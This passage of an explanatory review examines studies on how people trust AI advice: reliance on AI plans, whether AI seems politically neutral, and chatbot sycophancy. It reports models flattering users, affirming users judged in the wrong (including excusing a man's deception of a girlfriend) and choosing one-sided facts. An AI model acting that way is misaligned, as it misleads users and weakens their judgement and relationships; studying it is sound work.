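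In the first study, 200 people could choose to see a plan by GPT-4 for each event, and they did so for 81% of the events. People who trusted the AI more and themselves less were more likely to ask. Those who declined gained confidence in themselves, and those who asked gained confidence in the AI. These changes could reflect existing differences between people who ask for help and people who don't, so a second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of four events or to plan all four alone.

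The advice raised confidence in the AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation. On average, people with and without advice ended equally confident in themselves, so Colombatto and colleagues' conclusion that the advice raised self-confidence too is broader than their figures support. The advice weakened the link between people's confidence before and after planning. Compared with similar people without advice, those who began unsure finished slightly surer, and those who began sure finished slightly less sure. This result only narrowly passed the usual test of significance. The advice also did not change how confident people felt about the last event, which everyone planned alone.

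People with advice wrote fuller plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% for people without it. But the researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who planned alone included 24.7% of those steps, while people who saw the AI's plan included 17.9%. Readers may see little reason to look for missing steps when a plan is long and sensible.

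### What participants could expect from the AI

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the AI's advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But those people may have had reason to think the tool was reliable. Nobody told them that the researchers had picked the questions to make the AI fail, and they never learned which answers were wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were frequently right on all but the hardest question when the researchers gave them the same set.

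Someone who is 30% sure of their own guess, and has found that chatbots are usually right about films, has good reason to take the chatbot's answer. Even so, confidence of 76 in answers that are right 10% of the time is over-trust. It may be the kind that Lee and See describe as too coarse, where people trust a system as a whole and overlook the tasks it does badly. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether people would withhold as few answers if the AI were usually right.

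The experiments also can't show that people deferred because they thought a machine was objective. No group saw the same wrong answers attributed to a person, a website or a film guide. The people without AI saw no suggested answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of attributing an answer to AI from the effect of seeing any answer. People may also stop saying "I don't know" when a friend suggests an answer.

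Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones and found that people followed the AI more often, but the advisers wrote their own arguments and participants could not decline to answer. Another of their experiments suggests that merely seeing an answer has a limited effect on people who think they know better. Participants who were right about a question, and 95% sure on average, saw an AI message that simply named the wrong option. Only 17% switched to it, compared with 42% of those who discussed the question with the AI. In contrast, most people knew little about the film questions.

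No group in the film experiments saw a hedged answer either. Nearly all the stored answers were flat statements, some with invented details, such as the claim that one character drives a "2007 Fiat 500". In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubt reduced agreement with wrong answers, so "I'm not sure, but" might have preserved some of the film participants' doubt. The film experiments cannot separate the effect of firm wording from the effect of the answer itself.

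An AI that declined to answer doubtful questions would leave users with no answer to copy. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how withholding some advice affects people's acceptance of the rest. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or withheld advice on some, chosen at random. When the AI withheld some advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received, while those who did not tended to accept less. The advice was equally good in both conditions, so the extra trust was not a response to better advice. The researchers suggest that the selective AI spared the more knowledgeable users the effort of repeatedly weighing its advice against their own judgment.

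## Political arguments from a source thought impartial

Unlike the film questions, which had right answers, political questions often have none that everyone accepts. Two people can agree on what universal healthcare would cost and still disagree about whether to introduce it. People can also easily dismiss an argument from the other side by saying that the speaker is partisan and wants to win. A chatbot doesn't vote and may seem to have no stake in the matter.

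Perceived neutrality is the belief that a source has no side and no wish to persuade. It differs from perceived accuracy, since someone can think a chatbot often gets its facts wrong but has no side. If perceived neutrality makes people easier to persuade, it should matter most for arguments they would normally resist.

### Openness to the other side

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, ran four experiments with about 2,100 people in total. Within each experiment, participants all read the same argument against their own view on a divisive issue, and only the source label differed.

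In one study, 449 people read an argument about universal healthcare. Some thought ChatGPT had written it, and the others thought an expert on the subject had.

| Average rating | ChatGPT | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Wish to persuade | 5.26 | 6.54 |
| Informativeness | 6.35 | 5.82 |

The paper doesn't give the length of the rating scale, so it is hard to judge how large these gaps are, but chance is unlikely to explain them. In a parallel experiment, the human source was another participant, whom readers rated 4.64 for bias and 5.59 for the wish to persuade. The expert therefore seemed more partisan than a stranger, though this compares two separate experiments. Expertise had helped the nurse and the professor in the experiments on health and sunscreen, but in politics, a policy expert who argues for one side may look like an advocate.

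In one of the other two experiments, participants who read a message about vaccination were more receptive to the opposing position, and more willing to share the message and look for more information, when they thought it came from Bard (then the name of Google's chatbot) rather than a social media influencer. The other experiment used a message about gun control, attributed to either PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. Here the AI label also made people feel slightly warmer towards those who disagreed with them (40.5 against 36.0 on average).

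The results for the advocacy group and the influencer may reflect distrust of campaigners more than a preference for machines, since advocacy groups exist to take a side and many influencers earn their living by promoting things. The expert and the fellow participant are fairer comparisons, and people still thought the AI was less biased than either. But people can be willing to hear an argument without accepting it, and Lu and colleagues say their evidence that the AI label helps to change attitudes is preliminary.

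### Labels and changes of opinion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message of about 100 words in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, each with statistics and a quotation from an expert, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. One group read that the message came from an expert AI model, another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

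| Label | Rise in agreement (points) | Judged accuracy (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 |
| Human expert | 10.73 | 64.8 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 |

The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and the label did not significantly affect this change or how accurate the message seemed. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those who saw the human label, though these reported figures apparently include people who had not wondered about the author before the survey asked.

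The study found no clear difference between the AI and human labels, with a margin of error running from 2.9 points less persuasion with the AI label to 0.8 points more. The AI label may have reduced persuasion, but it is unlikely to have increased it by as much as one point. When the researchers left out people who doubted the label, the human expert's estimated advantage grew to 1.8 points, which chance could still explain. However, older participants did move about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

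Gallegos and colleagues may have missed an effect of neutrality because of the issues they chose. They deliberately used issues on which few people have firm views, such as salaries for college athletes and research on cooling the climate artificially, because messages on such issues are more likely to persuade. Someone with no firm view has little reason to suspect the other side's motives. By contrast, the participants in the experiments by Lu and colleagues all disagreed with what they read.

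The style of the messages may also explain why the label mattered so little. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a logical text full of evidence is credible whoever wrote it. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes related experiments by Robb Willer, one of the same researchers, in which AI and human messages were about equally persuasive to readers who didn't know who had written them. Readers credited the AI messages with logic and clear facts, and the human ones with stories and personal experience. An AI label may add little to a message that already reads like a neutral summary.

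### Conversations about conspiracy theories

People who believe a conspiracy theory have firm views and often distrust experts, so a machine that seems neutral might have a larger advantage with them than with other people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence chosen for each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. The believers may have listened because they thought the machine had no agenda, or they may have found its evidence convincing. Later experiments tried to separate these explanations by having an AI write every reply but varying whom people thought they were talking to.

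Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific ones. Neither the label nor a more humanlike style made a detectable difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people. Their test of the label was imperfect, though, because the word "expert" did not rule out a machine. In their comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

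In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) discusses a similar experiment that she and her colleagues report in *Artificial Influence?* The study had 1,690 American participants, each with at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that widespread fraud occurred in the 2020 presidential election. Those who had a conversation talked to GPT-4o, but thought their partner was ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The conversations made people less certain of most of these beliefs, and 29% of participants switched to the accurate position. The change was larger when people thought they were talking to a human expert, but not when they thought they were talking to ChatGPT.

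The clearest evidence against an advantage for machines comes from *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted that people would resist an AI less than a person, partly because it would seem more neutral. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and the final sample contained 554 who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among those who thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. Participants also rated the supposed person as more neutral than the AI.

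Perceived neutrality seemed to matter in this experiment, but it favoured the human. In the researchers' analysis, the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 points of the 5.9-point gap in persuasion. But they measured neutrality after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have rated their partner as more neutral for that reason.

The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a background story such as practising how to discuss complicated topics. Someone in training has little obvious reason to take sides, unlike the advocacy group in the gun-control experiment. Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those given the human label. If those people were harder to persuade, excluding them made the label look more effective than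 it was. A rewriting step meant to make the AI's replies sound human also left them less polite than a chatbot's replies usually are, which participants may have found odd from an AI but natural from a student.

The table compares these experiments.

| Study | Human source | Outcome | Effect of the AI label compared with the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Participant, expert, influencer or advocacy group | Perceived bias, openness | Less perceived bias, more openness |
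| Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert | Agreement with a policy | No detectable difference |
| Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" | Confidence in a belief | No detectable difference |
| Goel | Expert | Certainty of a belief | Less change |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee | Confidence in a belief | Less change |

None of the four studies that measured a change of belief or opinion found that the AI label increased it. However, in the debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's position than people who thought they were debating a human. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so people may have changed their minds first and then decided that their opponent was an AI.

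### Warnings of political bias

Besides labelling a source as neutral, researchers can test the effect of perceived neutrality by trying to reduce it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as rent control or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed the question with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. They rated their agreement with their original belief from 0 to 4 before and after the discussion.

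Just before the conversation, some participants closer to the Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some closer to the Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans learned that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given money to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Each group also saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party. The researchers could make the same company look like an opponent to both sides using genuine facts and photographs.

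| Shown before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about training data | 0.93 | 23% |
| Warning with facts and photograph of Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The claim about training data accounted for most of the warning's effect, since adding a mention of Altman made little further difference. Even after the stronger warning, people's views shifted almost three quarters as much as those of people who had seen no warning.

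A fourth group read a general warning that AI systems may be biased and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. This had almost no effect (0.017 standard deviations), according to *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an earlier version of the paper. People who saw the partisan warnings seem to have resisted because the AI was accused of favouring the other party, not because they thought the researchers wanted them to resist. If they had been trying to please the researchers, the general warning would probably have had a similar effect, since it also advised caution.

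*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar contrast in two experiments with 1,223 people. Participants who first read a message discrediting AI as a source trusted AI-generated information less in general, but a misleading AI-written article still influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the message. People can evidently distrust AI in general without applying that distrust to the text they are reading. An accusation of partisanship may be easier to apply because readers then know which of the chatbot's claims to doubt.

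Participants who saw the heavier warning wrote more than those who saw no warning, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Their replies were also more argumentative, according to an AI model that compared the transcripts in pairs. The warning therefore changed how participants talked to the chatbot as well as their opinion of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisan reasoning, in which people who feel they are facing an opponent look for counterarguments.

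Calling the change a "correction" also assumes the economists are right, and not all of the six beliefs were purely factual. One, that the federal government should balance its budget as a household does, is partly a recommendation.

### The number of facts

If people's views move almost three quarters as far after they read that a chatbot favours the other party, much of the persuasion must come from something besides perceived neutrality. The main candidate is the amount of information a chatbot provides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They gave the models different instructions on how to persuade and counted the checkable claims in the conversations.

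Models instructed to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.60 percentage points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Models instructed to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's own experiences, did worse than those given the basic instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.76. Because there were so few strategies to compare, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99.

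All of these participants talked to an AI, so a belief that machines are neutral cannot explain why some instructions worked better than others. But the researchers varied the instructions, not the number of claims, and a model that concentrates on evidence may also organise its argument better.

A later experiment limited how much the AI could write. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and earned more the more they persuaded people. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

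The researchers then brought 43 of the debaters back, let them practise against the AI, and compared them with the usual AI and a version that had to write at roughly a debater's length and speed. The usual AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The restricted version tied them, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way. The AI's lead therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available. However, length and speed changed together, and a slow AI that writes short messages may also make a different impression on people.

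Information and perceived neutrality partly overlap as explanations. In the 2025 experiments, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use evidence, and conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Hardly anyone could check that many claims in that time, so the claims could persuade people only if they took most of them on trust. Someone who thinks the chatbot is neutral has less reason to suspect that it chose facts to suit its case. It did so in these experiments because the researchers had told it which position to defend.

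### Gaining and losing neutrality

The results conflict less if perceived neutrality makes people willing to listen, and the argument itself then mostly determines whether they change their minds. In Lee and See's sequence, beliefs about a source influence attitudes and then behaviour, so an effect can fade at each step. Readers in the experiments by Lu and colleagues thought the AI was less biased and were more open to its message, but openness is an early step. In the studies that measured whether people changed their minds, all participants had already agreed to read a message or hold a conversation. Perceived neutrality may matter more outside the laboratory, where people can close the page.

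A chatbot may also lose more persuasive power when people stop seeing it as neutral than it gains from an AI label. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, the AI label could plausibly have added at most 0.8 points to a shift of about 10, or roughly 8%. The heavier warning about ChatGPT reduced persuasion by 28%. Most people who saw no warning in the warning experiment had no strong opinion about the chatbot's politics, so they had no suspicion for a reassuring label to remove, whereas the partisan warnings introduced suspicion.

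This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different subjects, models and kinds of persuasion. The label experiments compared an AI with a person, while the warning experiment compared the same AI with and without a warning about it. Nobody received that warning about a human adviser, who might have lost just as much influence. A better test would attribute the same argument to either an AI or a person, and describe that source as independent, as a supporter of the other party, or not at all.

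A chatbot's reputation may also depend on the year and the subject. The experiments by Boissin and colleagues and by Ballot and colleagues used almost the same procedure, but only the later one, on health, found that people changed their views more for a human. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots and are especially cautious about their health. In the United States, politicians of both parties have also accused AI systems of bias. If many people come to see a chatbot as favoring the other side, its arguments may become less persuasive to them even without a warning from researchers.

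### When the argument is sound

Accepting a good argument from a chatbot isn't over-trust. Among participants who strongly agreed with a belief before discussing economic policy, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavier warning. If the economists are right, the warning left more people with a mistaken belief. People who became less convinced of a conspiracy theory after talking to GPT-4 Turbo also benefited, whether they listened because it seemed neutral or because its evidence was good.

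Lu told Walsh that social media companies could reduce polarisation a little by attributing accurate and balanced information to AI, since people might then read it less defensively. Her colleague Zakary Tormala cautioned that their research did not consider whether the information was accurate. If people are also more open to false messages that they attribute to AI, the same approach could help spread falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their 2025 experiments and found that the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive had also made them less accurate.

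## Flattering chatbots and opinions taken as fact

In most of the political experiments, researchers had the chatbots argue against what people believed. In ordinary use, a chatbot is more likely to take its user's side. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy, and it is especially hard to notice when a question has no agreed answer.

Suppose a man walks out of his sister's birthday party after an argument and tells a chatbot about it the next day. The chatbot might make three kinds of claim:

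- a factual claim: "Your sister sent the invitation only two days before the party."
- a forecast: "She will call you within a week."
- a value judgement: "You were right to leave."

The wording is equally firm in each case. He can check the date of the invitation on his phone, and in a week he will know whether his sister called. But no fact he could look up would settle whether he was right to leave, since two people who knew everything about the party might still disagree. The judgement can also be badly supported, because it may depend on a factual error or on his account alone, without his sister's.

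This makes over-trust harder to define, because "You were right to leave" has no accuracy rate to compare the brother's trust with. Feedback can't help him either, since nobody will show him the right answer about the party. He can only judge the verdict by the reasons for it and whether its source seems fair.

### Who was in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the forum had decided the writer was. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

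The researchers also gave the models about 3,000 general requests for advice. Among replies that took a clear position, those from humans endorsed what the person had done or planned to do 39% of the time, and those from the models did so at a rate 48 percentage points higher. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than people do, also seems to be a difference in percentage points, since the human rate on the forum posts was zero and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. The researchers ran the tests in 2025 on models including GPT-4o and GPT-5, so current models may behave differently.

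Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the difference in average ratings, on seven-point scales, between people who got agreement and people who got criticism.

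| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, "AI" or "human" label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

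None of the experiments had a neutral adviser, so the gaps combine any confidence people gained from agreement with any they lost from criticism. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval.

It is also unclear how many people in the live chats ended up with a mistaken view. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, such as leaving someone out of a plan, where either side might have a good case, so some participants who became surer they were right may have been correct. The imagined quarrels came with a verdict from the forum, though its users may have stricter or odder standards than other people. The experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's verdict influences people, but weaker evidence that people trust it too much.

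In the live chats, the agreeing chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did. Most people would want an adviser to raise it, but participants across the three experiments rated agreeing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. Preference training on ratings like these would therefore teach a chatbot to agree.

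### Flattery that seems impartial

*AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), a news article from Stanford, the lead researchers' university, reports that participants called the agreeing and critical chatbots objective "at the same rate". This suggests, according to the article, that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

The evidence that people see flattering chatbots as objective is weaker than it sounds. It appears to come from a count in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants wrote a few sentences about their impression of the AI, and the researchers used GPT-4o to find the reflections that described it as objective, fair or unbiased. These made up 7% of the reflections on the agreeing AI and 8% of those on the critical one, a difference that chance could explain. More than nine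 in ten participants did not mention the subject, so their views on it are unknown. The researchers call the analysis limited and exploratory for this reason. The count shows that some people call a flattering chatbot objective, but not that most do.

The Stanford article suggests that people miss the flattery because it comes in neutral, academic language. One user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this behaviour, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money. This wording makes an excuse for the deception sound like analysis.

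But a neutral tone does not seem necessary. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote half the replies in the style of a close friend and the other half in a plain, machine-like style. The style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a clearer difference in how biased people thought chatbots were. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. For the topic of gun control, people stated how far they supported it and how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and made people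 more inclined to rate themselves above average for qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, and they preferred the flattering ones when they had a choice. Versions of the paper differ on how the disagreeing chatbots affected the extremity of people's views. The first version's abstract reports that they made views less extreme and less certain, but does not specify whether the comparison is with people's own earlier views or with another group's. The finding that people became more certain after flattery is safer to rely on.

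In the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people told they were in the wrong called the AI objective about as often as people told they were in the right. The topic may explain the difference. Someone who hears an opposing view on gun control can attribute it to partisanship, and warnings about a chatbot's political bias rely on that suspicion. An adviser who criticises someone's behaviour at a social gathering has no obvious reason to take sides. The measures also differ. Cheng and colleagues counted how often people happened to call the AI objective, which could easily miss a difference in how biased they found it.

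It can be reasonable to think better of a source because it agrees with you. A teacher who knows the answer to a sum rightly thinks better of a pupil who gets it. Suppose a man's sister is hurt that he left, and he asks a chatbot whether he was right to leave. If he is already fairly sure he was, the chatbot may seem more sensible when it agrees. But he would be wrong to count its good sense as further evidence that he was right, since its agreement was his only reason for thinking it sensible. The agreement is also very weak evidence if the chatbot would have told his sister that she was right to be hurt.

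### Agreement mistaken for evidence

A sycophantic chatbot can mislead people who are neither vain nor careless. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows this mathematically for someone who updates their beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. The person's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples come from the world, when the chatbot selected them to fit what the person had already suggested.

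In an invented example, a hundred people each have a friend who has stopped calling. Given what they know so far, each friend is 60% likely to be angry and 40% likely to be overworked. Sixty people tell a chatbot they suspect anger, and forty tell it they suspect overwork. Each then shows it the friend's last messages and asks whether they sound cold or tired.

An honest reader would call the messages cold for 80% of angry friends and 20% of overworked ones. The sycophantic chatbot answers as if each person's suspicion were true, so it says "cold" to 80% of those who suspect anger and to 20% of those who suspect overwork. Someone who hears "cold" and takes it as an honest reading should now believe in anger with this probability:

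(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%

The same calculation gives 27% for someone who hears "tired". These are the averages for each group:

| Suspicion | People | Belief in anger before | Belief in anger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 60 | 60% | 74% |
| Overwork | 40 | 60% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60% | 60% |

The people who suspected their friend was angry are now more sure of it, and those who suspected overwork have gone from 40% to 61% sure. But the average belief across all hundred people has not changed, whatever their friends actually feel, because the chatbot's answers contained no information about the friends. People who keep asking about the same suspicion become even more certain.

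Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot. Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 seems to support that guess, but it also fits the real rule. The table shows how many people had found the rule by the end.

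| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Instructed to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Instructed to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| Instructed to support the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no such instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot helped people no more than the one instructed to support their guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Random sequences helped people far more, presumably because some broke the pattern people had in mind. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. For instance, chance could explain the gap between the chatbots that contradicted people's guesses and those that supported them.

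Praise alone did not produce the lowest score, which fits a result from Rathje and colleagues. They found that flattering chatbots made people more certain and extreme by presenting one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped complimenting its users but still gave them only facts that supported their views might therefore do almost as much harm, and its sober tone might make the one-sidedness harder to notice.

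Unlike the number puzzle, the quarrel at the party has no right answer. But a value judgement usually rests on facts, and a chatbot can select those in the same way. If it reminds the brother of the late invitation and leaves out that he arrived two hours late, the verdict will seem better supported than it is, even if every sentence is true.

### The same verdict from an AI or a person

The second experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested whether a verdict affects people differently when they think it comes from a machine. All participants read replies written by an AI, but half thought another person had written them. Those participants rated the replies higher for quality and trusted the writer more, especially for honesty and good intentions. But whether participants thought the replies came from a person or an AI had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were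 to make amends.

Legal decisions show the same split. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) wrote two cases, an insanity plea and a parole request, in which either decision was defensible. In their first study, 196 people rated their support for a decision from 0 to 100, read an argument for or against it from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and rated their support again.

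The arguments shifted participants' opinions by about 5 to 9 points in the direction argued, with no detectable difference between the AI and human advisers. But participants approved less of the AI giving advice on the insanity plea, rating it 49.1 compared with 59.0 for the human. The gap on parole was similar, though less certain. Participants' approval of the adviser was unrelated to how far their opinions shifted.

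In a second study, 211 people heard from both advisers, who argued for opposite decisions. The two were again about equally persuasive, though participants still trusted the AI less. The gap was fairly small for competence and reliability (3.14 for the AI against 3.47 for the human) and much larger for moral qualities such as sincerity (2.54 against 3.48). As in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people's opinions of the adviser poorly predicted how far they followed its advice.

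In the quarrel experiment, the more objective people thought the adviser was, the larger the gap between those who got agreement and those who got criticism. Cheng and colleagues conclude that believing a machine is objective amplifies the effects of sycophancy.

That is one possible reading, but the gap could also widen because people listen more to criticism from an adviser they think is objective, which would be a benefit. The researchers also did not control whether people saw the adviser as objective, so some people may have called it objective because its reply had already convinced them. And the result applies whether the adviser was labelled an AI or a person, so it does not show that people thought the AI was more objective.

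### Unfair offers

The belief that machines are rational may also affect how people respond to a machine's decisions. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) first confirms that people hold this belief. On a scale from 1 (decisions based on "feeling") to 9 (decisions based on "reason"), participants rated a typical AI at 8.35 and a typical person at 4.33.

Another experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Each of the 626 participants learned that the other player wanted to keep 90 cents of a dollar and give them 10. Of those who thought the proposal came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who thought it came from a person.

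The researchers suggest that people bargain less emotionally with an opponent they consider rational. In their analysis, participants' beliefs about how much the proposer relied on reason statistically accounted for the difference. But they asked about those beliefs only after participants had decided, so some may have been justifying their choice. The researchers also mention that people may expect less fairness from a machine. Refusing ten cents punishes a greedy person, but people may see little point in punishing software.

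Whichever explanation is right, accepting the money is different from accepting an opinion, because a participant could take the ten cents and still think the offer was outrageous. More than half of the people who dealt with the AI turned the offer down, although refusing cost them money.

### Treating an opinion as a fact

In *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Parshall reports that the ethicist Cody Turner thinks flattery may have a particularly strong effect when it comes from a computer, because users subconsciously see computers as more objective than people.

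The experiments on quarrels and court cases support only part of this. An AI's verdict changes people's opinions, but in all three experiments that compared an AI with a person, the person's verdict changed opinions about as much. People also thought better of the person as an adviser. Even on a task with right answers, naming the emotion on a face, people did not think an algorithm was more certain than a person. If people have a special respect for machines, it does not seem to extend far into moral and emotional matters.

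Treating an opinion as a fact is also more specific than moving towards it. The brother would have to think that the chatbot had discovered who was in the wrong, so that anyone who disagreed, including his sister, was mistaken. Ratings of trust, bias or being in the right do not measure this. A direct test could give people the same verdict from a chatbot, a friend or a counsellor, and ask whether two well-informed people could reasonably disagree about it. If people answered "no" more often when the verdict came from the chatbot, Turner's worry would have much better support.

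People know roughly what a friend's support means. When a friend says "You were right to leave", the brother can allow for loyalty. Meng, a critic, pointed out in a letter to *Science* that people are also likely to flatter one another, and that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic (reported in Simanaitis Says, 2026). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) that how much agreement is appropriate depends on the role people expect the AI to play. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, assistant, editor and neutral outside opinion, often without separating these roles. The brother may therefore get the kind of answer a loyal friend would give and read it as the opinion of an outsider with no reason to take his side.

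## Warnings, confidence displays and sources

Designers who want people to stop believing wrong answers can add a warning, a confidence figure or a list of sources to the screen, or ask people for their own answer before showing them the chatbot's. Any of these might reduce the number of wrong answers people accept, but so would making people reject every answer. A remedy for over-trust has to lower belief in wrong answers more than in right ones, so that Anna, who accepted nearly everything, becomes more like Carla than like Ben.

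Some of the remedies described so far were never tested on whether they help people tell good advice from bad. The verification tool for health advice and the payments for accuracy in the film experiments were tried on AI answers that were nearly always false. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that tested three other remedies on 400 people, who solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The remedies were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

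### What "85% confident" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied factuality indicators, features that help people judge whether an answer is true. In March 2025 they showed mock-ups of a medical chat to eight American chatbot users, aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence figure would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings in the same interview.

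Suppose the chatbot tells the homeowner that it is 85% confident the crack in her wall is cosmetic. If the figure is the chance that the answer is right, there is a 15% chance that the crack is more than cosmetic. If it is the share of the answer that is accurate, she may conclude that the crack is harmless and some minor detail is wrong. If it means that the chatbot has checked its answer, she has no reason to look into the crack further.

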